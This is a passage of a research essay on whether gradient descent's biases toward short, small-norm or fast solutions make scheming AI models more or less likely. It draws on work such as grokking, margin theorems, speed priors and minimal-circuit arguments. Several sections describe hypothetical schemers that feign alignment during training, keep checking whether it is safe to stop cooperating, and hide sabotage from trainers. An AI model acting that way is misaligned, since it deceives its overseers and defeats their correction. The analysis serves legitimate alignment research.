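| Two types of bracket | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% | 19.5% |
| Nested sums | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 21.3% |
| Fragment of English | 0.8% | 12.7% | 39.3% | 38.4% |

The penalties gave nearly the same results on the two counting languages, but on the harder languages only the description-length penalty kept the network close to the exact solution. A sample of training strings always has accidental patterns, and a network can lower its training loss by fitting them with small, very precise weights. The L2 penalty on a weight of 0.02234 is small, but the description-length penalty is large because writing the weight as a fraction, 1,117/50,000, takes many bits. Musat's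 theorem requires constant precision, which rules out such weights.

The evidence about gradient descent is much weaker. This description length gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so Abudy and colleagues could test only the other penalties, and they did so only on the three easiest languages, with one penalty strength and one random seed. With the L2 penalty, the test loss ended 0.3%, 2.1% and 4.4% above the optimum. With no penalty, it went from 0.1%, 0.0% and 0.8% above the optimum to 0.2%, 0.1% and 1.0%, so plain gradient descent barely moved away from the exact solution.

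The description lengths rose sharply under gradient descent, from 274 bits to more than 5,500 for the simplest language. But changing a weight from 1 to 0.9998 adds many bits and has almost no effect on what the network does, so the increase doesn't show that it switched to a different algorithm.

Abudy and colleagues blame the training objective for the failure to learn exact rules. In the parity experiment by Shaw and colleagues, the objective favoured the short solution but the optimiser still didn't find it, which points to a separate problem. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) used a different search method with a description-length objective to find small networks for several formal languages, and proved that some of them are correct on inputs of every length.

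### The smallest adder

The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos keeps a public leaderboard for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. The smallest entry with hand-set weights has 10 parameters, and the smallest trained entry has 62. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a smaller trained transformer with 57 parameters.

The contest counts distinct parameters, not bits, and contestants build much of the solution into the architecture, so it doesn't measure which solution training would produce in a large network. But Zarechnev examined each trained network for ways to shrink it further, and his notes show which simplifications training had already found. One version could place the ten digits anywhere on an arc of an ellipse, and training made the ellipse an almost perfect circle, with axes in a ratio of 1.005. In another case, training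 made two weight matrices quite different, although making them identical would have saved parameters. A network that had to use one matrix for both roles also learned to add perfectly.

The choice of training examples also mattered. About one run in ten succeeded when most of the examples were ordinary sums. All three runs succeeded when Zarechnev started with many sums that need long carries, such as 9,999,999,999 + 1, and gradually reduced their share.

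### A margin theorem that predicts an algorithm

The best case of a proven bias predicting what happens inside a network is *modular addition*, or addition on a clock face. On a clock with seven hours, 5 + 4 is 2. Researchers who took apart networks trained on this task found that they use rotations. The network places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi k a/p$, where $p$ is the number of hours and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. It adds the angles for $a$ and $b$ and gives each possible answer $c$ a score of

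$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

which is highest when $c$ is correct.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, showed that maximizing the margin leads to this method. They considered networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input, trained on all $p^2$ questions, where $p$ is prime. If the network has at least $4(p-1)$ units, then in every solution with the widest possible margin, each active unit uses a single frequency and the units together use all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies.

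A unit's average contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of three weights. The norm limits the sum of the squared weights. If a unit divides that sum equally between two frequencies, each weight shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ and each product by a factor of about 2.83. The two products then add up to about 71% of what one frequency gives, so a unit contributes most when it uses a single frequency.

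Using many frequencies across the network helps because their errors cancel. With seven hours and only $k=1$, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.62. Averaged over all three frequencies, the correct answer still scores 1, but every wrong answer scores −0.17.

This theorem meets the first of the four conditions for supporting a goal-selection argument, because it ranks networks that give the same answers but compute them differently. Morwani and colleagues also construct a network that answers every question correctly without using single frequencies, and its margin is smaller.

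But the solution with the widest margin isn't the smallest. A network that uses a single frequency can get every answer right with far fewer active units, so a preference for small circuits would favour it.

The theorem also has narrow conditions. It assumes training on every possible question, so it makes no prediction about unseen ones. Its norm sums the cubes of the units' sizes, which isn't what weight decay penalises. In an experiment with ReLU units and ordinary L2 regularisation, the strongest frequency typically had about 90% of a unit's power, so the match was only approximate. The theorem describes the best possible network, and *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) points out that it doesn't cover when the structure forms during training.

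In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a network develops its solution during training. They trained 512 ReLU units with AdamW on addition modulo 23. Each unit settled on one frequency, and together the units used all 11. For units that square their input, trained with infinitely small steps from small initial weights, they proved that one frequency comes to dominate each unit. It is the one that starts out largest and best aligned between the unit's input and output weights. Which frequency a unit learns therefore depends on chance, but the network as a whole ends up with the same method.

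### Memorising first

A network trained on only some of the questions often memorises them first and answers new ones badly. Long after its training accuracy becomes perfect, it starts to get new questions right. This delayed improvement is called *grokking*.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to competition between two mechanisms in the network, called circuits. One memorises and the other does modular addition. A circuit's *efficiency* is the score it gives the correct answer per unit of weight norm. If both circuits can produce a score of 10, but memorising takes a norm of 20 and adding takes a norm of 10, the L2 penalty is four times as large for memorising. The network learns to memorise first because that is faster, and weight decay later shifts its weights towards the more efficient circuit.

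Memorising should require a larger norm as the training set grows, while addition should require the same norm for any number of examples. Varma and colleagues confirmed both predictions in small transformers trained on addition modulo 113. The two circuits should therefore be equally efficient at some critical number of examples, and memorising should be more efficient below that number.

They tested this by training a network on all 12,769 questions until it could add, then continuing to train it on a small subset. When the subset was smaller than a threshold size, accuracy on the other questions fell from 100% to nearly zero. As they had predicted, the strength of the weight decay made no difference to the final accuracy. Near the threshold, some networks learned a mixture of the two circuits, and one network got 83% of new questions right.

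Efficiency and program length are different measures. Different random seeds produced circuits with quite different efficiencies, and Varma and colleagues suspect this is because the circuits used different frequencies to compute the same sum. But a lookup table also gets longer with every example, while a program for addition doesn't, so with enough data addition is both more efficient and shorter. Consistent with this, *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) reports that a network's compressed file size, an upper bound on its description length, rises while the network memorises and falls when it generalises.

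With less data, the two measures disagree even on this task. Each answer on a 113-hour clock takes about 6.8 bits to store, so the Python expression (a+b)%113, at nine characters or 72 bits, is shorter than a table of 11 answers. Varma and colleagues put the critical number of examples a little below 1,500. At 1,400 examples, weight decay can still favour memorising, even though the stored answers alone take about 9,500 bits, over a hundred times as long as the expression. A transformer has no built-in remainder operation, so its own shortest description of this addition is longer than nine characters. But a preference for short Python programs would still predict the wrong result for most training sets below the threshold.

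The theory doesn't explain why grokking also happens, though more slowly, without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that an implicit bias, such as the one towards wide margins, may have a similar effect to weight decay. Other theories attribute the delay in generalization to a change in how the network learns partway through training.

### More data can change the choice

While modular addition has one general solution and one that only memorises, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, studied a task where several patterns all help on new examples from the same source. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was small or large. The digit's colour also hinted at the answer, as did a watermark at the edge of the image, which could take many forms.

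Their theory is that a network picks the feature with the lowest total cost in bits,

$$L + N \times D,$$

where $L$ is the cost of describing how to use the feature, $N$ is the number of training examples and $D$ is the extra cost per example of predicting imperfectly. Suppose that colour has an $L$ of 100 bits and a $D$ of 0.5, while shape has an $L$ of 1,000 bits and a $D$ of 0.1. Colour is cheaper up to 2,250 examples, and shape is cheaper after that.

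The networks did switch in this way. In one set of experiments, more data moved them from relying on colour to relying on shape. In another, where the watermark was the best predictor but took longer to learn, more data moved them from shape to the watermark. They then did worse on images where the watermark was no longer reliable. Across all the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

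This is impressive, but a feature has a short "description length" here if the network learns it from few examples, not if a short program computes it. Marty and colleagues estimated $L$ by training the same kind of network on data where only one feature was useful, and adding up its extra loss on new examples until it had learned the feature. By this measure, the parity of 30 inputs is extremely long, although a one-line program computes it. At about one bit per example, Abbe and colleagues' failed run alone comes to around 100,000 bits. Marty and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that a network's choice between features can be predicted from how quickly it learns each one alone and how well each one predicts.

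$D$ is the same for goals that fit the training data equally well, so the amount of data doesn't affect the comparison between them. The theory then predicts that the network learns whichever goal is easier for it. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining lowers $L$ for complex features, because the model has already learned parts of them. If so, how easily a network with random weights learns a goal may be a poor guide to how easily a pretrained one does.

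### One clean solution

Almost all of these tasks have a single exact rule that the researchers knew in advance, and the alternatives are approximations or lookup tables. Varma and colleagues point out that their explanation of grokking depends on this, because it needs a clear gap between memorising and generalising circuits. A language model has many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and they differ widely in efficiency and in how fast they develop.

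A schemer and an aligned model would both have general methods that keep working as the training data grow, so extra data wouldn't make either one less efficient, as it does a lookup table. The informative experiment would train a network on data that two general solutions fit fully, one with a shorter program and the other with smaller weights. Abbe and colleagues' ring of 15 inputs, where the transformer learned the longer program, comes closest, but it compares program length with degree instead of norm.

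## Does gradient descent favour fast computation?

A schemer's goal may be short to describe, but the schemer has to think longer than an aligned model to arrive at the same behaviour. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes speed as the one respect in which schemers simply do worse. If training favoured fast computation strongly enough, it could cancel the advantage of a shorter goal. But people use "speed prior" for several different preferences, and one can heavily penalise extra thinking that another barely penalises.

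### What a thousand extra steps cost

The computer scientist Leonid Levin combined speed with description length by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If a program $p$ takes $t(p, x)$ steps to produce the output $x$, the Levin complexity of $x$ is

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\,|p| + \log_2 t(p, x)\,\},$$

where $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. Doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit of code.

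Suppose an aligned model takes a million steps and a schemer takes 1,000 more. Under Levin's rule, the extra steps add $\log_2 1.001$, or about 0.0014 bits, to the schemer's complexity. If each bit halves a model's probability, that makes the schemer about 0.1% less likely. A schemer whose goal was 50 bits shorter would have to run about a million billion times as long as the aligned model for the two to be equally likely.

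The logarithm comes from a way of searching through all programs at once. In phase $i$, a computer runs each program of length $l \le i$ bits for $2^{i-l}$ steps. Each phase takes about twice as long as the last. A program that is one bit longer, or takes twice as many steps, finishes one phase later. Levin complexity therefore measures how long the search takes to produce an output.

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, turned this search into a probability distribution, which he had first set out in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). He wanted the total probability of everything that takes longer than $t$ to compute to shrink in proportion to $1/t$, so he made each phase half as likely as the one before. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that, up to a constant factor, his prior gives each program a weight of

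$$\frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p, x)}.$$

They proposed a variant with $2^{-|p|}$ in the numerator, which matches Levin's rule. In Schmidhuber's version, one extra bit of code lowers a program's weight as much as a fourfold increase in running time. The original speed prior therefore penalises length, relative to time, more heavily than Levin's rule does.

Other versions use the number of steps instead of its logarithm, taking either the maximum over all inputs or the average. If a model takes 10 steps on each of 99 easy inputs and 1,000 steps on a hard one, its maximum is 1,000 and its average is about 20. Ten extra steps on each easy input would raise the average by about half but leave the maximum unchanged.

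Two measures of a circuit's complexity are its *size*, the number of gates, and its *depth*, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Computing the parity of 20 bits takes 19 two-input XOR gates, and the depth is 19 if they form a single chain but 5 if they form a balanced tree.

| Version | What it counts | Cost of 1,000 extra steps on top of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Levin complexity | Length plus log of running time | 0.0014 bits |
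| Schmidhuber's prior | Twice the length plus log of running time | 0.0014 bits |
| Maximum running time | Steps on the slowest input | 1,000 steps, or none if only faster inputs need them |
| Average running time | Steps on a typical input | 1,000 steps times the share of inputs that need them |
| Circuit size | Gates | 1,000 gates, at one gate per step |
| Circuit depth | Longest chain of gates | Up to 1,000, or none if the steps can run in parallel with others |

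If the probability of a circuit halved with every gate, the penalty for the 1,000 extra gates would be 1,000 bits, about 700,000 times the penalty under Levin's rule. That would easily outweigh the advantage of a goal that was 50 bits shorter.

### How much extra thinking scheming takes

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out that going along with training serves its goal. It has to keep checking whether it can safely stop. If it also sabotages its trainers' work in the meantime, it has to hide the sabotage.

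He thinks the first is probably easy for a capable model. The second could be much harder if the trainers keep setting traps, and he compares it to planning a coup in a police state that controls much of what you see. The third is optional, because a spy who pretends to be loyal can act exactly like a loyal employee, though a saboteur can't.

Carlsmith gives a rough estimate for the first kind. He considers a network with 1,000 layers that performs at most 10,000 sequential steps per input. If deciding to play along with training takes ten steps, and the model does nothing useful until it has decided, scheming uses about 0.1% of the computation. He had earlier estimated that the simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He concludes that scheming's speed disadvantage is probably larger than its simplicity advantage, but that both could easily be too small to matter given the noise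 from things like when training stops.

Under Levin's rule, a given share of the computation matters far less than the same share of the parameters, whereas the comparison of percentages assumes that they matter about equally. Ten steps in 10,000 again add 0.0014 bits, while 0.0001% of a trillion parameters is a million parameters, which would hold far more than 0.0014 bits. Carlsmith's conclusion is more plausible on what he calls the contributor reading, where wasted computation matters because it lowers the model's reward. Even then, the loss of reward depends on whether the model could have used those ten steps for anything else. He acknowledges that a model might do some of its scheming in parallel with useful work.

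### Every setting of the weights takes the same time

None of the theorems about margins, norms, rank, frequency or degree has a term for running time. It's hard to see how one could for an ordinary network, since Belrose is right that each pass takes a fixed amount of time. Multiplying by a weight of zero takes as long as multiplying by a weight of 0.37. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, and running time adds nothing to that slope because it is the same whatever the weights are.

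Hubinger himself says that speed in machine learning is traditionally "more of a hard cap than a soft bias", because the size of the model limits how long it can run. A cap excludes algorithms that need too many steps, but it doesn't favour the faster of two algorithms that both fit. Carlsmith's hypothetical network has ten steps per layer, so the schemer's decision to play along takes one layer. A cap would exclude the schemer and keep the aligned model only if the designers chose exactly the right number of layers out of about a thousand.

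Gradient descent could still favour fast computation indirectly. According to a comment on Hubinger's post *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), a simple feedforward network uses each weight only once per pass, so every round of a loop needs its own copy of the weights. Training also has to build each copy separately, because an update to one layer doesn't carry over to the next. In such a network, a preference for few weights would also be a preference for few steps. Transformers reuse their weights at every position in the text, but in parallel, so this doesn't give them a loop within a single pass. Recurrent networks apply the same weights repeatedly in sequence, so a preference for few weights would no longer favour few steps.

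A preference for *small* weights can even favour using more layers. Suppose a network with skip connections has to double its input, and each layer turns its input $x$ into $x + wx$. With one active layer, $w$ must be 1, so the sum of squares is 1. With ten layers that all have the same $w$, each $w$ is about 0.072 and the sum of squares is about 0.05. Weight decay would therefore spread the computation over ten layers.

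Belrose and Pope describe modern networks as ensembles of shallower ones, which suggests the opposite tendency, a bias towards low effective depth. This is the closest thing to an implicit speed bias in a fixed architecture. But it is an observation about some networks, not backed by a theorem that training favours the faster of two algorithms, and the network runs all its layers whichever algorithm it learns.

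### Loops, chains of thought and explicit penalties

Running time can vary if a network loops or writes out its reasoning. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an anonymous post from 2022, considers networks that run a chosen number of times before each action. The number of runs has to be a whole number, so an ordinary gradient can't adjust it. The post therefore leaves the choice to developers, who would start with very few runs, train the network, and allow a few more only if it performed badly. Developers already have a reason to keep the number of runs low, because doubling the runs per task halves the number of tasks they can train on with the same compute.

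A limit on computation favours speed, but that preference comes from the people who set the limit. Designers can also build a network that learns when to stop, and add a penalty to the loss for each extra step, much as weight decay adds one for large weights. Without that penalty, the gradient favours stopping earlier only if doing so improves the answers.

The same distinction applies to reinforcement learning on written reasoning. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus 0.00001 for each token (a word or piece of a word), 1,000 extra tokens reduce the reward by 0.01. If the reward depends only on the answer, short and long chains of reasoning get the same reward if both reach the correct answer. A length limit is another hard cap.

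Long reasoning can lower the reward even without a penalty for length. If each extra token had a 0.001% chance of spoiling the answer, 1,000 extra tokens would also lower the expected reward by about 0.01. This is again Carlsmith's contributor reading. Extra reasoning could just as well raise the reward, since it often catches mistakes.

Hubinger suggests that chains of thought might create a preference for a low average running time, because the model would use only as much reasoning as each input needs. On easy inputs, it might answer directly without thinking about scheming. He expects less benefit on hard inputs, where the model has to reason at length anyway and scheming may still be the easiest way to reach a good answer. He also doubts that such a preference would generalise well. Moreover, a penalty on written tokens does not penalise reasoning inside a single forward pass.

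### Small weights can mean slow programs

The two theorems that connect weights with programs and circuits treat running time in opposite ways. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* has no term for running time. Its looped transformer runs until it halts, and Musat leaves networks with time limits to future work.

A short program can play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, but it would need far longer than the age of the universe. A looped transformer could run this program with a few small weights. A preference for small weights in such a network would favour the slow program over a much longer one that plays nearly as well but takes only a second. It would also favour a schemer that works out its trainers' wishes afresh every time, however long that takes, over a model that stores them.

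Jacot counts gates, and a circuit can't loop, so a program that repeats a 100-gate operation a million times needs a circuit of 100 million gates. Jacot notes that the smallest circuit is a poor substitute for the shortest program mainly when the program's running time is much larger than its description length, as it is for the chess program.

Jacot's measure $R$ also favours parallel computation. One half of the proof measures a circuit with $n_\ell$ gates in layer $\ell$ by

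$$\left(\sum_\ell n_\ell^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

A thousand gates count as 1,000 in a single layer but as about 31,600 in a chain. The same exponent appears in the definition of $R$, so $R$ is the closest thing in these theorems to a penalty on long chains of reasoning. Jacot suspects, however, that the exponent is an artefact of the proof or the definition.

The current theorem doesn't show that gradient descent favours fast computation. Jacot hopes for a proof about training, but it would need a different measure, one that is smooth enough to optimise and has the right shape. The current theorem is also far too loose to establish a difference of 0.1%.

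### Can the smallest circuit be a schemer?

Even if training provably favours small or fast circuits, some of those circuits might be schemers. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked in *Open question* (2018) whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", his term for a system that performs well only because doing so serves some other goal.

Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task couldn't contain a daemon. If a daemon reasons that it should predict well, one could replace the reasoning with its conclusion. The new circuit would be smaller and would always try to predict well.

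But the part to remove may be hard to find. The daemon's reasoning might be mixed in with the rest of the computation, or even encrypted, and then no efficient procedure could turn the circuit into the smaller one. A smaller circuit might still exist, but the obvious way to prove it, by showing how to build one, doesn't work.

Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that even the smallest circuit could be deceptive. His argument relies on the fact that the fastest way to search for a model doesn't usually find the fastest model. Similarly, someone with ten seconds to choose a route will take the first one that works, which may not be the shortest.

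Hubinger imagines a set of tasks on which the fastest search procedure sometimes finds a deceptive model, and combines them into one large task, which is to solve any given task from the set. If the smallest circuit for the large task works by searching for a model and then running it, the circuit contains that fast search procedure. On at least one task, the search will produce a deceptive model, so the circuit will behave deceptively.

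Christiano's trick of removing the unnecessary reasoning doesn't help here. The deceptive reasoning belongs to a model that the circuit finds while running, so it isn't written into the circuit in advance. Making the search reject slow models would take extra gates.

This argument concerns whether deception is possible and gives little evidence about how likely it is. Its premises are that fast searches sometimes find deceptive models and that the smallest circuit works by search. Vendrov rejects the second premise. The same reasoning would also apply to any other trait that a fast search sometimes produces, including harmless ones.

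### Storing a goal or working it out

The anonymous post makes the best case that speed could help. It compares three kinds of model. An honest model stores a good stand-in for the training objective and pursues it. A fast schemer stores the same stand-in, a different goal, and a test for whether training is over. A simple schemer stores only its own goal and works out everything else each time it runs.

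The fast schemer is longer and slower than the honest model because it has the same parts and some extra ones. A preference for any mixture of short length and speed would therefore rule it out. The simple schemer is shorter than the honest model but slower, so the result depends on how heavily the preference weights speed relative to length.

If the simple schemer's description is 50 bits shorter than the honest model's but it takes 1,000 more steps to run, the two score equally when the penalty is one bit for every 20 steps. Levin's rule penalises each extra step in a million-step run about 35,000 times less than that, so it favours the schemer by almost 50 bits. A penalty of one bit per step favours the honest model by 950 bits.

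The post argues that storing a fact usually takes less computation than rediscovering it, because rediscovery means considering several wrong answers first. Its example is chess programs, where making up for a few years of better heuristics takes an exponential increase in computing power. This shows that stored knowledge can save a great deal of time, but not how strongly training favours saving that time. The post calls the argument an intuition.

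The honest model in this comparison stores its objective, but a corrigibly aligned model would work out the training objective at run time, as the simple schemer does. Compared with the corrigibly aligned model, the schemer needs only a few extra steps to decide to play along and to check whether it can stop. Its speed disadvantage could therefore be much smaller than the computation needed to work out the training objective.

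A schemer might avoid repeating even that computation by remembering its conclusion. If it takes 1,000 steps to decide to play along and then relies on the result for 10,000 tasks, the decision adds an average of a tenth of a step per task. The post concedes that a speed prior may have no effect on models whose memory lasts from one task to the next, and recommends avoiding such memory.

Carlsmith points out that if a schemer's conclusion has to be stored in the weights, it takes up parameters, much as a goal does. Training might also strengthen the stored rule "do well in training" and remove the goal that originally led to it, so the model would stop being a schemer. A schemer also can't decide permanently whether it is safe to stop cooperating with training, because its situation keeps changing.

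### Does a preference for speed generalise badly?

Hubinger has a different reason for doubting that speed will help. He thinks models selected for speed might perform too badly for anyone to want them. His evidence is *double descent*. As a network gets larger, its errors on new data often fall, then rise to a peak at about the size where it can just fit its training data, and then fall again. Hubinger treats the smallest network that fits the data as the fastest one. In the translation experiment he uses, that network is at the peak, so it does worst on new data. He concludes that real-world data favour simple explanations over fast ones, and that developers will move towards larger models and away from speed.

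But the experiment varied the network's width (the size of its internal representation at each layer) and kept the number of layers fixed. A wider network does more multiplications, but most of them can run in parallel, so it doesn't need more steps in sequence. The result is evidence against gradient descent favouring the smallest circuit, but not against it favouring a shallow one. Language models with quite different ratios of depth to width can perform about equally well, so a moderate preference for shallow networks might reduce performance only slightly.

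The peak may also reveal little about how developers train. A commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* argued that the peak disappears if training stops when performance on held-out data stops improving. Carlsmith cites a similar point from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, that current models don't fit all their training data. Hubinger writes in the post that inductive biases matter least at the peak, because a network that can barely fit its data has few ways to do so. The peak therefore doesn't test how a small penalty on computation time would affect a much larger network, which can fit its data in many ways.

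Some speed priors provably generalise well. Filan and colleagues proved that if a deterministic program can produce a sequence in polynomial time, a predictor using their prior makes a number of mistakes that grows at most logarithmically with the sequence's length. This predictor is idealised, because no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the prior exactly. Their prior follows Levin's rule, under which a schemer's 1,000 extra steps add 0.0014 bits to its penalty.

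## Does the order of learning matter more than the endpoint?

Length, norm and speed are all used to compare finished models. But a model could also end up with a goal because it acquired that goal early and nothing later in training pushed it to change. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger treats this possibility separately. Training has *low path dependence* if similar runs reach essentially the same solution whatever happened early on, and *high path dependence* if they can end in very different models depending on what happened along the way.

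He finds evidence for both high and low path dependence. For high path dependence, he cites a study in which fine-tuning the language model BERT many times on the same data produced models that sometimes generalised alike and sometimes quite differently. For low path dependence, he cites grokking, where networks settle on the exact algorithm after a long period of seemingly disorganised learning, and the finding by Mingard and colleagues that training and random sampling produce similar functions. When he gave the talk, he leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

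Variation between runs differs from the influence of early stages on later ones. Every run could learn the same things in the same order, and that order could still determine what the model has learned when training stops. Hubinger allows for mixed cases like this, but he analyzes the two extremes.

### Proxies and long-term goals

Hubinger's argument for high path dependence starts with *proxies*, rough stand-ins for the training objective. In the game where the coin is always at the right-hand edge, "go right" is a proxy for "get the coin". While the model learns proxies, it also learns about the world and eventually about its own training.

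If the proxies come to match the training objective perfectly before the model understands its training, the model ends up internally aligned. It stays that way because scheming wouldn't get it more reward. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely when the training objective is complicated, because refining a nearly correct proxy brings less and less extra reward, and much of the early improvement on hard tasks comes from learning how the world works.

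Hubinger expects the model to understand its training while its proxies are still flawed, so it will know more about what training rewards than its proxies make use of. Gradient descent could close this gap by replacing the proxies with a pointer to that knowledge, which would make the model corrigibly aligned. But the pointer has to be exactly right, and every error in it lowers the reward. Gradient descent could instead turn the proxies into long-term goals, so that a goal of getting gold coins in this episode becomes a goal of getting them indefinitely. Such a model would work out that it should pursue the training objective for now, and would immediately use everything it knows about that objective. He thinks this route is shorter and improves the reward faster.

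He says the proxies have "crystallized" at that point. A schemer that wants gold coins earns the same reward as one that wants paperclips, so the gradient of the reward no longer favours either goal. Only regularisation, such as weight decay, still influences which goal the model has.

This version of the argument depends on claims about the order in which networks learn things and whether what they learn early persists, rather than on schemers having short goals. It also avoids Carlsmith's objection about the model that ends up wanting hydrogen, because the schemer's goal is whatever proxy it picked up in training. Theorists have studied both the order of learning and the persistence of early learning in small networks.

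### Strong patterns first

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how such a network learns from small starting weights. They split the relationship between inputs and correct outputs into *modes*. Each mode links a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs, and its strength $s$ is a singular value of the input-output correlation matrix.

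If the two layers have weights $a$ and $b$ on a mode, the network's value for that mode is $ab$ and the correct value is $s$. In suitable units of time, training changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(s-ab).$$

Each weight's growth is proportional to the other weight, so almost nothing happens while both are near zero. If the two start equal, their product $u = ab$ follows

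$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u).$$

While $u$ is tiny it grows exponentially, like $e^{2st}$, and it levels off as it approaches $s$. Growing from a small value $\varepsilon$ to within $\varepsilon$ of $s$ takes a time of about

$$\frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one millionth, a mode of strength 3 takes about 5.0 units of time and a mode of strength 1 takes about 13.8. The ratio of the two times is 2.8, and it approaches 3 as the starting weights shrink. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached about 0.00014.

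The loss therefore falls in steps separated by long plateaus. On each plateau the weights are close to a *saddle*, a point where the slope of the loss is zero but some direction still leads downhill, as at the top of a mountain pass. Theorists call this process saddle-to-saddle learning.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), by the same three researchers, applies this to a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The difference between animals and plants accounts for more of the data than the difference between birds and fish, so the network learns it first.

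The two-layer network learns in stages because of its depth. A network with a single matrix can represent the same functions, but starting from zero, each of its modes approaches its target as $s(1-e^{-t})$, so strong and weak modes are half learned at the same time. At $t = 5$, the single-matrix network has learned 99% of each mode, while the two-layer network has learned all of the strong mode and 2% of the weak one. With enough time, both would compute the same function, so we can't use a theorem about the endpoint to tell them apart.

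The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights that line up with the modes. Simulations that started from small random weights still agreed well with it. So did some simulations with nonlinear tanh units, though Saxe and colleagues expected the agreement for nonlinear networks to depend on the task.

### When a proxy gives way

Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, described the whole course of training for networks that multiply input $i$ by $u_iv_i$. They proved that, as the starting weights shrink to zero, training jumps from saddle to saddle until it reaches the best fit with the smallest L1 norm. A jump occurs when an input's correlation with the remaining error, added up over time, reaches 1 or −1 in suitable units, and that input switches on.

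In their two-input example, the correct multipliers are −0.2 and 2. The network goes from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6), and then to (−0.2, 2). The first multiplier initially has the wrong sign because the first input is correlated with the second and acts as a proxy for it. Once the second multiplier becomes nonzero, the first returns to zero, and it later becomes nonzero again with the correct sign.

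The same rule applies to a case closer to the argument about goals. Suppose the correct answer is always 1 or −1. A faint input equals 0.3 times the answer, and a loud input equals the answer nine times in ten and its opposite otherwise. At first the loud input's total grows at a rate of 0.8 and the faint one's at 0.3. The loud input switches on at time 1.25, and the network relies on it alone until about 7.0, when the faint input takes over completely. Without the loud input, the faint one would have switched on at 3.3, so the loud input, which is only a proxy for the answer, delays learning of the exact rule. If training stopped at time 5, the network would have learned only the proxy.

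The model stops relying on the proxy, the loud input, only because the proxy is sometimes wrong. If it were always right, it would fit the training data perfectly by itself, no error would remain, and the model would never learn to use the faint input. This doesn't depend on the length of the program needed to compute either input.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports something similar in nonlinear networks. Its experiments used data in which a simple feature and several more complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones made no difference. The result held across several architectures, datasets and optimisers.

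A completed run of a two-layer diagonal network ends at the smallest L1 norm regardless of the order of learning. With three or more layers, the starting weights can change the endpoint. In *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that these deeper networks end at the smallest *weighted* L1 norm. The weighting depends on the relative sizes of the starting weights, even as all of them shrink towards zero.

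They explain this in terms of distance and speed. An input's speed is its correlation with the answer, and its distance depends on its starting weights. In a three-layer network, doubling all of an input's starting weights halves its distance. Suppose the only training example has inputs 1 and 1.5 and the correct answer 1. If both inputs start with the same weights, the network learns to use only the second. If the first input starts with weights twice as large, the network learns to use only the first. In a two-layer network, growth is exponential, so this head start becomes negligible as the starting weights shrink. In a three-layer network, growth is faster than exponential, and the head start keeps its effect.

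Order also helps explain the results on matrix factorisation. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* examines whether training from a tiny start is greedy about rank, and according to Zhao and colleagues, there is theoretical and experimental evidence that it is. A greedy process looks for a good fit of rank 1, and moves to rank 2 only if rank 1 isn't enough. That would explain why training in the earlier 4-by-4 example reached a rank-1 fit, even though a rank-2 fit had a much smaller nuclear norm. The greedy rule doesn't carry over to diagonal networks, where inputs can switch off again.

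### One unit at a time

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) give a common account of these stages in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They call a solution simple if the architecture can express it with few *units* (hidden neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads). For ReLU networks, this means the function has few kinks. This measure also differs from description length, since a weighted sum needs only one unit however many bits its coefficients take.

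Part of the account is proven for networks of any depth. Any point where a narrow network would stop learning has counterparts in every wider network of the same type. Units with identical weights also receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and together act as a single unit.

The explanation of how training moves from one stage to the next is partly heuristic and covers only two-layer networks. It attributes the separation between stages to the data in linear networks, where stronger modes grow faster, and to the random starting weights in linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention in transformers. For example, if each unit has a weight $v$ that grows at a rate of $v^2$, and two units start at 0.001 and 0.0009, the second is still below 0.009 when the first reaches 1. As this account predicts, making all the modes equally strong removed the later plateaus in simulated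 linear networks but only shortened them in linear attention.

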